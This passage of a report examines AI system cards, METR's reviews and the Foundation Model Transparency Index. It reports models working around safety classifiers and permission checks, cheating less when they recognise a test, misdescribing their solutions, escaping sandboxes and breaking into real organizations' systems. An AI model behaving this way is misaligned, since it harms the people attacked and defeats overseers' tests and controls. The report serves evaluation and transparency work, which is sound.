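| Model welfare | 27 | What the model appears to prefer, and whether it expresses distress | 5.1: a mildly positive view of its own circumstances |
| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, mathematics, science and professional work | 5.1: as good as Fable 5 or better on coding benchmarks, at about half the cost per task |

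The September card has no section on intended uses, and it refers readers to Anthropic's usage policy for prohibited ones. A deployer has to infer the intended uses from the capability tests, some of which are informative. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. This is much more relevant to a customer than an exam score, but it is an average over many kinds of project, so a firm that wants only one kind still has to run its own trial.

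Training data gets a single paragraph. Anthropic lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It explains how its web crawler follows website owners' instructions, but not how much text it used or which sources supplied most of it. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in this part of the November card. OpenAI's short card for GPT-3 was more specific in 2020, so cards have grown longer since then without disclosing more about training data.

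Important disclosures can also be easy to miss in a long document. One page of the 319-page June card disclosed that Anthropic had begun to limit Claude's effectiveness when users asked for help in developing frontier language models. Willison was struck, as the title of his post suggests, that users might receive worse help without knowing it. A model card should tell users about this sort of limit. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models shows that the company had revised its description of these safeguards by June 11, two days after publication. The company also corrected several graphs labelled with the wrong model's name.

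### How close to a threshold

In the part on risk thresholds, Anthropic applies its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it tests its models for catastrophic risks and publishes the findings. A model reaches the first threshold for biology and chemistry, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

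Some of the evidence comes from an exercise in which teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants on the first problem and 14 of 16 on the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic observed that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and was a poor judge of which technical details mattered.

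The 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 16 participants is wide, from about 57% to 93%. The figure is also based on what participants believed they could have done alone, so a comparison with similar teams working without the model would be stronger evidence. The feasibility scores are more useful for the decision about CB-2, because a plan that would fail in the laboratory can't replace an expert, even if the model saved a lot of time in writing it.

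Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what higher number would have changed it, so readers can't tell how much further the model would have to improve. On AI research, he thinks the company got the decision wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 had reported that the company's measures did not show a sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI. A few days before the November card, the nonprofit METR estimated that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Because that range includes values on both sides of two, readers told only that the model has not crossed the line can't tell how easily a slightly different estimate would have reversed that conclusion.

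### Who runs the tests

Anthropic ran most of the September tests itself. It also uses outside testers and considers their findings when deciding whether to release a model. METR, which specializes in studying what AI agents can do without supervision, has examined several of these models before release.

For the November card, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR found Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. METR based these findings on an early version of the model and on observations made by September 23, nearly seven weeks before the release. OpenAI's outside testers had also had to work with an early version of GPT-4.

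METR sees more than the public does. For Mythos 5.1, it received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff, and had ten business days of access to a version whose reasoning it could read. But its involvement is a narrower endorsement than readers might easily assume. In its summary for Opus 5.5, METR says it did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess the model's alignment.

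### What a success or a failure can support

As with the early tests of GPT-4, success in a fair test shows that a model has an ability, but failure may only mean that the testers didn't elicit it well. When a released model refuses a question about weapons, for example, testers learn that its refusals work but not whether it could answer. Anthropic therefore runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version of its models, which has no safeguards.

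High scores can also mislead, because a model may have found the answers online, seen them in training or exploited a fault in the grading program. The September card prints the blocklist Anthropic used for Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test, so readers can check one precaution against inflated scores.

Tests can also become too easy to establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. In June 2026 METR tried to find a quick bound for Mythos 5 by giving it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish a bound. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model had misread subtle instructions and pursued the wrong measures of success. METR said a more confident assessment would require more time,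 more tests and more information from Anthropic.

Anthropic had a similar problem in September when it tested how well Mythos 5.1 could run a covert influence campaign. The helpful-only version scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. But the test could no longer distinguish between strong models, and its targets were simulated people. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, which is more informative than a pass would have been.

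For safeguards, the developer hopes to see no failures at all, and the question becomes how many clean trials are enough. Suppose that a model fails in a share p of conversations. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures it allows in a billion similar conversations |
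|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 300 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but 1,000 trials without a failure cannot rule out three million failures in a billion conversations. Those trials may also provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent ones if the tester wrote 20 prompts and reworded each one 50 times, since a model that handles one version will probably handle the others.

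An average failure rate is less useful for judging the risk from someone who keeps trying. If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 0.3% chance of success, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers therefore need tests by determined attackers as well as a large sample of ordinary requests.

Anthropic also draws evidence from its own staff's use of the model. In September, its monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic attributes these cases to efforts to finish the user's task. The figure has the great advantage of coming from real work instead of staged tests. But at that rate, a billion outputs could still include up to 100,000 such cases, plus any the monitoring missed.

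Developers also need to report both how often a model refuses legitimate requests and how often it helps with malicious ones, much as Mitchell and colleagues asked them to report both kinds of error for classifiers. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5, working as an agent without the usual additional safeguards, helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model it compared, but also refused malicious requests least often. Readers need both results because a security company and a school might reasonably weigh them differently and prefer different models.

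### When the model recognizes a test

The statistical bound assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines this assumption. A model that has learned to associate certain situations with tests may avoid cheating in them but still cheat in ordinary use.

Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in its automated audit, which puts a model through large numbers of staged scenarios. For each transcript, an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have influenced a concrete choice. As cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports, the share of transcripts at this level has risen with almost every recent model:

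| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Cheema, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, credits Anthropic for making the measurement but objects that the November card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. Awareness might make Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse in the audit than elsewhere, or change only minor choices. Without knowing which, a reader can't correct the card's other results for the effect.

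To illustrate a possible correction, suppose a model recognizes 43% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 570 of 1,000 trials without misbehavior provide evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound on the misbehavior rate rises from 0.3% to about 0.5%. That increase is tolerable, but the evidence is much weaker if the model mainly recognizes the scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave. This is a serious possibility because scenarios designed to tempt a model often look artificial.

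An outside experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong contributor, peralice (2026), placed two models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating. In some runs, the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark for measuring agents' behaviour. This statement reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. A tester who made the purpose obvious in this environment would therefore have seen Fable 5.2 cheat about a fifth as often as it did without the statement.

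Peralice spent only a couple of days on the work, calls it very tentative, and later replaced a more alarming title. The details still suggest caution in reading low scores. In most of peralice's test environments, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated, and at first it seemed "almost unbelievably honest". On closer inspection, it had sometimes misdescribed its own solutions. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed grading, although nothing had been planted there to tempt it.

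The fall in sandbox escapes by Mythos 5.2 could therefore mean that Anthropic trained the model to respect limits, or that the model became better at noticing that the sandbox was part of a test. Running the same scenarios with and without cues that they are tests, as peralice did, would help separate these explanations, and a developer could do it on a much larger scale.

### When a model takes real targets for simulated ones

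A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations.

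AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its real targets were part of the exercise. This mistake does not fully explain the incident, because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers saw similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

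The recommendation matters to card writers because a developer could otherwise dismiss every bad result by arguing that the model had detected the test. A model that cannot distinguish real people from simulated ones is dangerous for that reason alone. However, AISI had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that come with Fable 5, so the 9 runs in 43 do not estimate what ordinary users would see.

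Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four further cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained the fourth case. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident as serious.

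The four cases in 481 million transcripts don't give a useful failure rate, because most of those transcripts presumably gave the model no internet access and therefore no chance to attack anyone. A useful rate would need the number of occasions on which the model could have done so. In the September card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. The tests before each release had therefore left the company more confident than its later evidence justified.

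### METR's review of the risk report

The assessment of "low" is based on a separate and even more detailed document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Its second section, on misalignment in high-stakes settings, makes eight main claims over nearly 60 pages, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have been detected. It also lists ways the argument could fail, including more evaluation awareness than the company believes. The public version omits some material.

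METR reviewed this section with access to withheld evidence and published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk in July, but METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

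The most important part of the review is the reason the models were judged safe, which the shared conclusion leaves out. The assurance might carry over to a more capable model if it rests on good training and monitoring, but if it rests on the models being unable to do enough damage, it weakens with each improvement. Anthropic released three upgrades between September and November.

The review also shows how withholding material can distort a public document. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for some omissions, since a detailed account of what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. But ordinary readers could not have corrected for the omissions without a reviewer who could see the withheld evidence and was free to publish an unwelcome judgement.

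METR's reviews depend on Anthropic's cooperation and cover only a small part of what one developer's cards contain. Nobody has done a comparable check of the bias results or the mental health tests. Still, the work was useful even before METR reached a conclusion, because Anthropic found the fourth security incident while preparing transcripts for METR.

### Comparing one company's card with another's

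In the first week of September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic released its 5.1 models, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Meta released Muse Spark 1.3. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) explains why it is difficult for a customer choosing between them to compare their cards.

The first obstacle is length. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words, which would take almost 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest on average. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, the article's companion website, lists GPT-6 Astra's card at 28,000 words, the longest from OpenAI in the set. xAI, by contrast, published no extensive card for any Grok model before Grok 4.6 in August.

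The companies also use the documents for different purposes. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards consist largely of capability benchmarks, while others give much more space to safety tests, behaviour or the decision to release. Google has sometimes split its documentation between separate documents. For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, it published a short model card that still had a heading for intended use, and put its tests for severe risks in a separate report. The card's length alone would therefore understate how much Google documented, but a customer would find the intended uses faster in that card than in any of Anthropic's recent ones.

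Companies' scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable, because one company may let its model reason for longer, give it better tools, or run only some of the questions. Anthropic generally takes other developers' scores from their own publications or public leaderboards, although it reruns some tests itself. The best models also now score close to the maximum on several familiar benchmarks, so small differences between them mean little. Harder tests show larger differences, but their scores can't be compared with earlier models' scores on the old tests.

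Campsie and colleagues don't blame developers for inventing their own tests, since the old ones may no longer capture the abilities or risks that matter. But this makes it harder for readers to compare models from different companies. OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned model", while Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 in its audit. Neither statement helps readers judge whether Astra is better aligned than Mythos, because each company is comparing its own models by its own methods. Some readers may even think worse of Anthropic for reporting a decline, mistaking candour for poor performance.

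Specialists have started to read the cards for other readers. Mowshowitz writes reviews that Campsie and colleagues compare to books. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* judges how transparent and verifiable the June card is and compares it with four earlier cards from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google. Campsie and colleagues instead reduced each model's documentation to a trading card, with a few scores and a sentence or two on its strengths and weaknesses. The trading cards are shorter than the one or two pages that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind, and they have no room for the test conditions on which the scores depend. But they put several companies' models in the same format, which the companies themselves have not done.

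### Bias and social impact

Disaggregated evaluation was the most important part of the 2019 model card. In Anthropic's September card, political even-handedness, social bias and election integrity take up seven of about 210 pages. About three of those pages concern the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. In this test, a model reads a description of two people from different social groups and answers a question about which of them did something. When the description does not give the answer, the model should say it cannot tell, and choosing the person who fits a stereotype counts as bias.

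The benchmark is a reasonable check for one kind of prejudice, but it does not measure whether the model summarizes women's medical records less accurately than men's, or gives worse legal advice to people who write in a regional dialect. The card covers language somewhat more, with two multilingual tests in the capabilities part and a warning that quality varies by language. The table of contents has no heading for energy use or carbon emissions. The card mentions the workers who rate and attack the model, and it includes a promise of fair pay but no figures.

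For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed developers and examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models, along with 183 post-release evaluations. Developers' reporting on social impact was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Academics, nonprofits and other outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

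That division of labour works for some subjects. An academic with ordinary access to a model can send it thousands of questions about people from different groups. But outsiders can't find out where the training data came from, what the developer paid the people who moderated it, or what equipment the training used. Reuel and colleagues found that developers tended to give such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or a regulation required them.

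Critics of this shift argue that developers now write at length about disasters that may never happen and neglect existing harms. A biased model can disadvantage people every day without any single failure serious enough to count as an incident. The people affected often don't know that a model was involved, so they can't complain. Developers also benefit from focusing on catastrophic risks, because finding that a model is below the risk threshold lets them release it, whereas publishing a table of unequal error rates invites criticism and perhaps lawsuits.

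The case for the new priorities begins with harms such as an engineered epidemic, which could kill millions of people and could not be undone by correcting the model. Developers are also the only ones who can test for such risks thoroughly, because they control the versions without safeguards and cannot safely share them with everyone. If outsiders are good at measuring bias, a developer might reasonably spend its scarce expert time on weapons and sabotage. The incidents of 2026 strengthen this case, because models broke into real systems and investigators needed transcripts that only the developers and testers had.

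The current cards also cover more of the harms people already face than the criticism implies. In September Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 was about as good as Opus 5 on child safety and mental health, slightly more even-handed on political questions, and slightly worse on election integrity, though within the margin of error. It also reported that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about tracking and surveillance. These results show more about how the model handles sensitive subjects than about whether it works equally well for different people.

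Anthropic published few results by group, though it devoted 40 pages to capabilities and 27 to the welfare of the model. Concern for the gravest risks justifies putting them first, but it doesn't explain this shortage. Many of the capability tests already have a right answer and an automatic grader, so Anthropic could rerun some of them with prompts in different dialects, or with details that identify the user as old or young, and publish the differences. This would not require biologists or security experts. The results would cover only a few tasks, as any such results must for a general-purpose model, but deployers would know where to start looking.

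### Reporting each test properly

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), proposed in August 2025, addresses how evaluations are reported, a narrower problem that affects every part of a card. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set it out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks and comes with a three-page template.

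Under STREAM, a developer explains which threat a test is relevant to, gives an example question, and describes how it graded the answers. It identifies the model version and what the testers did to bring out the model's abilities. It reports the number of runs, the uncertainty in the scores, and how human experts or novices did on the same questions. It also explains how it interpreted the results, including what results would have overturned its conclusion.

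This last item would answer Mowshowitz's complaint about the biology threshold. Anthropic reported the participants' opinions, the graders' estimates and the model's weaknesses, but a reader also needs to know whether a feasibility score of 5 or 8 would have changed the decision. Stating this before the test would be better still, because a company about to release a product has a reason to set the threshold just above the latest score.

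A reporting standard cannot improve a weak test. A developer could complete the whole template for a benchmark that all recent models pass, or for one that the model easily recognizes as a test. STREAM also lengthens documents that few people finish, although a fixed order would let readers go straight to what they need. It would help most with comparisons. If two companies reported elicitation, sample size and human scores in the same way, readers could see whether their results differ because of the models or the methods.

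The same template should cover evaluation awareness. For each important safety test, developers could report the failure rate with and without signs that the model is in a test, and the number of runs behind each rate. Some other details, such as realistic questions about making weapons, are too dangerous to publish, but developers could show them to an outside reviewer on the terms METR had in October, with the reviewer free to publish any disagreement.

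## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: scoring what companies disclose

System cards are hard to compare partly because each company decides what goes into its own. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores every company on the same 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what the company has made public. Each yes earns one point. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published three editions. The Stanford check of OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-4 in May 2024 was part of the second edition.

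The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. This edition covers models available in 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so the scores do not reflect the very long system cards of 2026.

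### How the scoring works

In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company released it. The remaining 36 cover downstream use, such as the number of users and how the company enforces its acceptable use policy.

The researchers invited 23 companies to write a report answering every indicator, and seven did. For six other important companies, the researchers wrote the reports themselves from public documents and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. Two people then scored each of the 1,300 answers independently. They disagreed on 138, about 11 per company, and settled those by discussion.

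Each company then had a week to first respond to its scores. Many later emailed or met with the researchers. On average, companies corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19.

| Company | Model | Score | Author of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Company |
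| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | Researchers |
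| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Researchers |

Two careful readers could disagree on 11 answers about the same company, so a gap of a few points between companies means little. The gap between IBM and most of the others is far too large to dismiss as disagreement between readers. Wan and colleagues disclose that the Stanford center that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these did not affect the results.

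### Three indicators

The indicator for data size reads "Is the size of the data used in building the model disclosed?" The 2023 version, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Responsible AI resources*, required a figure precise to one significant digit, such as 4 trillion tokens. AI21 Labs met this standard in 2024 by disclosing a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, but failed the indicator in 2025 because it gave no figure. Ticking one of the broad size ranges on the European form would also have failed the 2023 standard.

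A developer passes the risk evaluation indicator if it tests the model's risks before release and publishes the results at the same time as the model. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI passed. IBM published seven scores from a set of tests called ATTAQ, including 0.85 for discrimination and 0.81 for leaking personal information, where a higher score is better. Google, Meta and DeepSeek each earned a point on a different indicator for listing the risks they considered, but they failed this one because they did not publish timely results.

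IBM's answer also shows that the standard for a pass can be lenient. Wan and colleagues quote scores for Granite 3.0, although the model being assessed was Granite 3.3. IBM may also have tested the newer version, but Mitchell and colleagues would have wanted those results on the card.

One of the indicators for real-world use covers the company's policy on keeping and deleting users' data. OpenAI passed. Anthropic had published a policy but failed because the policy didn't make clear how a deletion request would change the training data for current and future models. This matters to users who want a conversation removed, since deleting it from their account doesn't help if a copy stays in the training data. But Anthropic would also have scored zero if it had published no policy.

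### Three editions

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Source of information | Public documents | Reports by the companies | 7 reports by companies, 6 by the researchers |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

In the first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), no company scored more than 54, yet 82 of the indicators were each met by at least one company. A company that copied its competitors' best practices could therefore have scored 82. This is good evidence that most of the secrecy was a choice, although the same disclosure may burden some companies much more than others.

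The average score rose by 21 points within seven months. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) attributes the improvement partly to the index itself. Companies could now include previously unpublished information in their reports, and they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. The change of method therefore raised scores by getting companies to disclose more to the public.

### Why the average fell in 2025

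Much of the fall from 58 to 41 comes from changes to the index rather than from companies disclosing less. Wan and colleagues replaced or revised most of the indicators and made several of them harder. For example, a company could previously earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, however general, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

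The mix of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index in 2025 and averaged 21.5 points. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of about 6 points, compared with 17 for the overall average. Among those nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

Reports written by the researchers also tend to score lower, since outsiders cannot disclose what a company has never published. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. Some of this gap may exist because companies that decline to write reports are more secretive anyway. To check, Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on inherently public material, such as terms of use or downloadable weights. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6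 out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5.

The best evidence of a real decline comes from comparing what the same company disclosed about the same subject in both years:

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of the training data; computing power, energy and carbon emissions for training | None of these figures |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power | No supplier |
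| OpenAI | How reviewers and software detect misuse, and the penalties for it | A brief remark that the model can refuse to generate some images |
| Meta | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips used in training | The type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number of chips |
| Meta | Categories of harmful behaviour that it tried to prevent in Llama 2 | No equivalent for Llama 4, and no technical report |

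Neither new entrants nor the change in who wrote the reports can explain these losses, because AI21 Labs, OpenAI and Meta wrote their own reports in both years. But Wan and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate regression, so the table does not show how common it was.

Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that declined in 2025 said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

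### What companies withhold and what they don't know

A company can miss a point because it is withholding a fact, because it has never tried to find out, or because nobody has the information. These cases need different remedies, but all score zero unless the company explains that somebody else holds the information.

| Missing information | Who has it | Who had disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in the final training run | The developer | IBM and Writer |
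| Sources of licensed training data | The developer | IBM |
| Cost of building the model | The developer | IBM and Writer |
| Overlap between training data and capability tests | Nobody, unless the developer measures it | No company |
| Energy used by rented computers | Often only the cloud provider | IBM and Writer, for training energy of any kind |
| Detailed statistics on how much people use the model | The developer for its own service; often nobody for downloaded copies | No company |
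| Industries and people affected by the model | Nobody in full | No company in 2023 |

The clearest case of withholding is the amount of computing power used in a training run, which a developer knows roughly because it plans and pays for the run. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026), a researcher at Our World in Data argues that the leading companies could publish this figure right away. Publishing it requires no new measurement, whereas a public reporting system for security incidents takes time to set up.

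Google told the index researchers that it refused because figures for computing power and model size, together with details of the architecture and data, could help competitors reconstruct its methods and attackers find weaknesses. This is a reasonable argument against publishing everything at once, but a much weaker one against publishing a single rounded figure for computing power, which Ritchie proposes as a start.

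Companies often admit that they are withholding information. Anthropic answered 27 indicators by stating that the information was proprietary, Google acknowledged non-disclosure on 30, and Amazon did so on 33. These were about half of the indicators each company failed. A company that calls information proprietary concedes that it has it, but a company that gives other reasons for non-disclosure may not. Google, for example, also cited the difficulty of measuring some downstream effects and the lack of a standard method for reporting environmental impact.

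IBM and Writer may have had less to lose by answering. IBM put the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. IBM and Writer also sell mainly to other businesses, which may want to know about training data and safeguards before they build a product and take on some of its risks. The three highest scorers all have such customers, which suggests that buyers may be able to get more disclosure by insisting on it.

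The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index found that none of the 10 companies disclosed any of the industries, individuals or regions that their models affected. OpenAI could have published more about its customers, but it could not have traced every letter, program or hiring decision that people produced with GPT-4.

Wan and colleagues responded by replacing most of these indicators with simpler ones, such as the five largest products built on the model, the number of monthly users, and the largest business customers. Companies can report these, but a list of customers does not show how their products affected people. Anthropic has gone further than most by analysing what people asked for in a million conversations with Claude, but this still does not measure the consequences.

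Since 2025 a company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks a fact and naming the organization that has it. A company that rents computers from a cloud provider, for instance, may not know how much energy those computers used. The rule is fair to developers and tells the public whom to ask, but it makes high scores easy to misread. The company Writer scored 100% on usage data, although Wan and colleagues report that no company provides detailed statistics about how much people use its model. Writer and IBM both say they lack important information from the businesses that deploy their models.

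### Train-test overlap

Train-test overlap is the extent to which a test's questions also appear in the model's training data. It can inflate a model's score, and Dodge and colleagues found it in C4. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results in 2025, but none adequately disclosed this overlap.

Suppose a developer wants to report how much a test overlaps with its model's training data. The model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly, for a score of 80%. The developer finds 200 of the questions in the training data. The model got 190 of those right (95%) and 610 of the other 800 right (about 76%). The 76% is more relevant to a customer with new problems to solve. The gap would be a good reason to investigate whether the model memorized answers, though the 200 questions might simply be easier.

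Only the developer can run this search if the training data are secret. The developer already has the data and the questions, and the search should take little computation compared with training. But the result can only leave an advertised score unchanged or cast doubt on it, so companies have little commercial reason to publish it.

The search is also not conclusive, because software finds exact copies easily but may miss reworded or translated questions and new problems in the style of the test. A report of zero overlap might therefore reflect a narrow search. A useful disclosure would describe how the developer searched, how many questions it found, and how the model scored with and without them. That would leave some uncertainty about contamination, but far less than the current lack of disclosure does.

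### Disclosure is not good conduct

The index measures whether a company discloses its practices, regardless of whether those practices are good. In an example from Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025), a company that discloses paying its data workers one cent an hour gets a point, while a company that pays $20 an hour without disclosing it gets none. The example is a fair defence of the method, since the public can criticize the first company's wages only because it disclosed them. But anyone who read the ranking as a list of responsible companies would wrongly favour the one that pays one cent an hour.

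The scores do not measure safety or accuracy either. The researchers judge what companies write and do not audit the underlying records, so a false statement could earn the same point as a true one. The scores also do not measure depth. IBM earned one point for seven risk scores, and Anthropic earned one point for its much more extensive tests of Claude 4. A checklist of public statements could not have revealed the weaknesses that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring.

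Scores also depend on a company's effort. Companies gained an average of 9.71 points after seeing their initial scores, almost as much as the 11-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025 the researchers gave companies sample answers for the first time, and almost every answer from IBM followed the sample format. Sample answers make reports easier to compare, but they also help companies learn the least they must write for each point.

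The AI agent's results suggest that companies lost some points because searchers missed their disclosures, not because the companies kept the information secret. For the six companies whose reports the researchers wrote, the agent found more relevant information than the human team on an average of 13 indicators per company, while the humans found more on 8. The agent sometimes returned irrelevant material, so people still had to check its results, but the 2023 edition had relied on human searches alone. Customers have little chance of finding a disclosure that specialists can miss after weeks of work. Companies would help both groups by putting the information in one place.

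### EleutherAI's criticism

Within days of the first edition, EleutherAI, which built the Pile, published a critique called *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. Its four authors included Nathan Lambert and Stella Biderman, who had co-written the Pile's datasheet. They argued that the index was presented as a measure of model transparency but measured how well a company had documented a commercial product.

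Their main example was BLOOM-Z, an open model from a large research collaboration. They found more than 10 indicators that made no sense for it, including some about users' data that nobody was collecting. They also found errors. For instance, the index's researchers had marked BLOOM-Z as not disclosing who owned its computers, although its research paper gave this information. EleutherAI calculated that BLOOM-Z deserved 85%, while its published scores averaged 52% across the main topics. The critics acknowledged that they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had. That is a reason to check their total, but readers can verify the individual errors themselves.

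Critics also objected to the equal weighting. Releasing a model's weights and training data lets other researchers test a developer's claims directly, yet EleutherAI calculated that the two together earned only 3 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 48 even though OpenAI had refused to describe its size, data or training method. The critics called the index a "mostly pay-to-win game" because companies could raise their scores by hiring people to write documents of little value.

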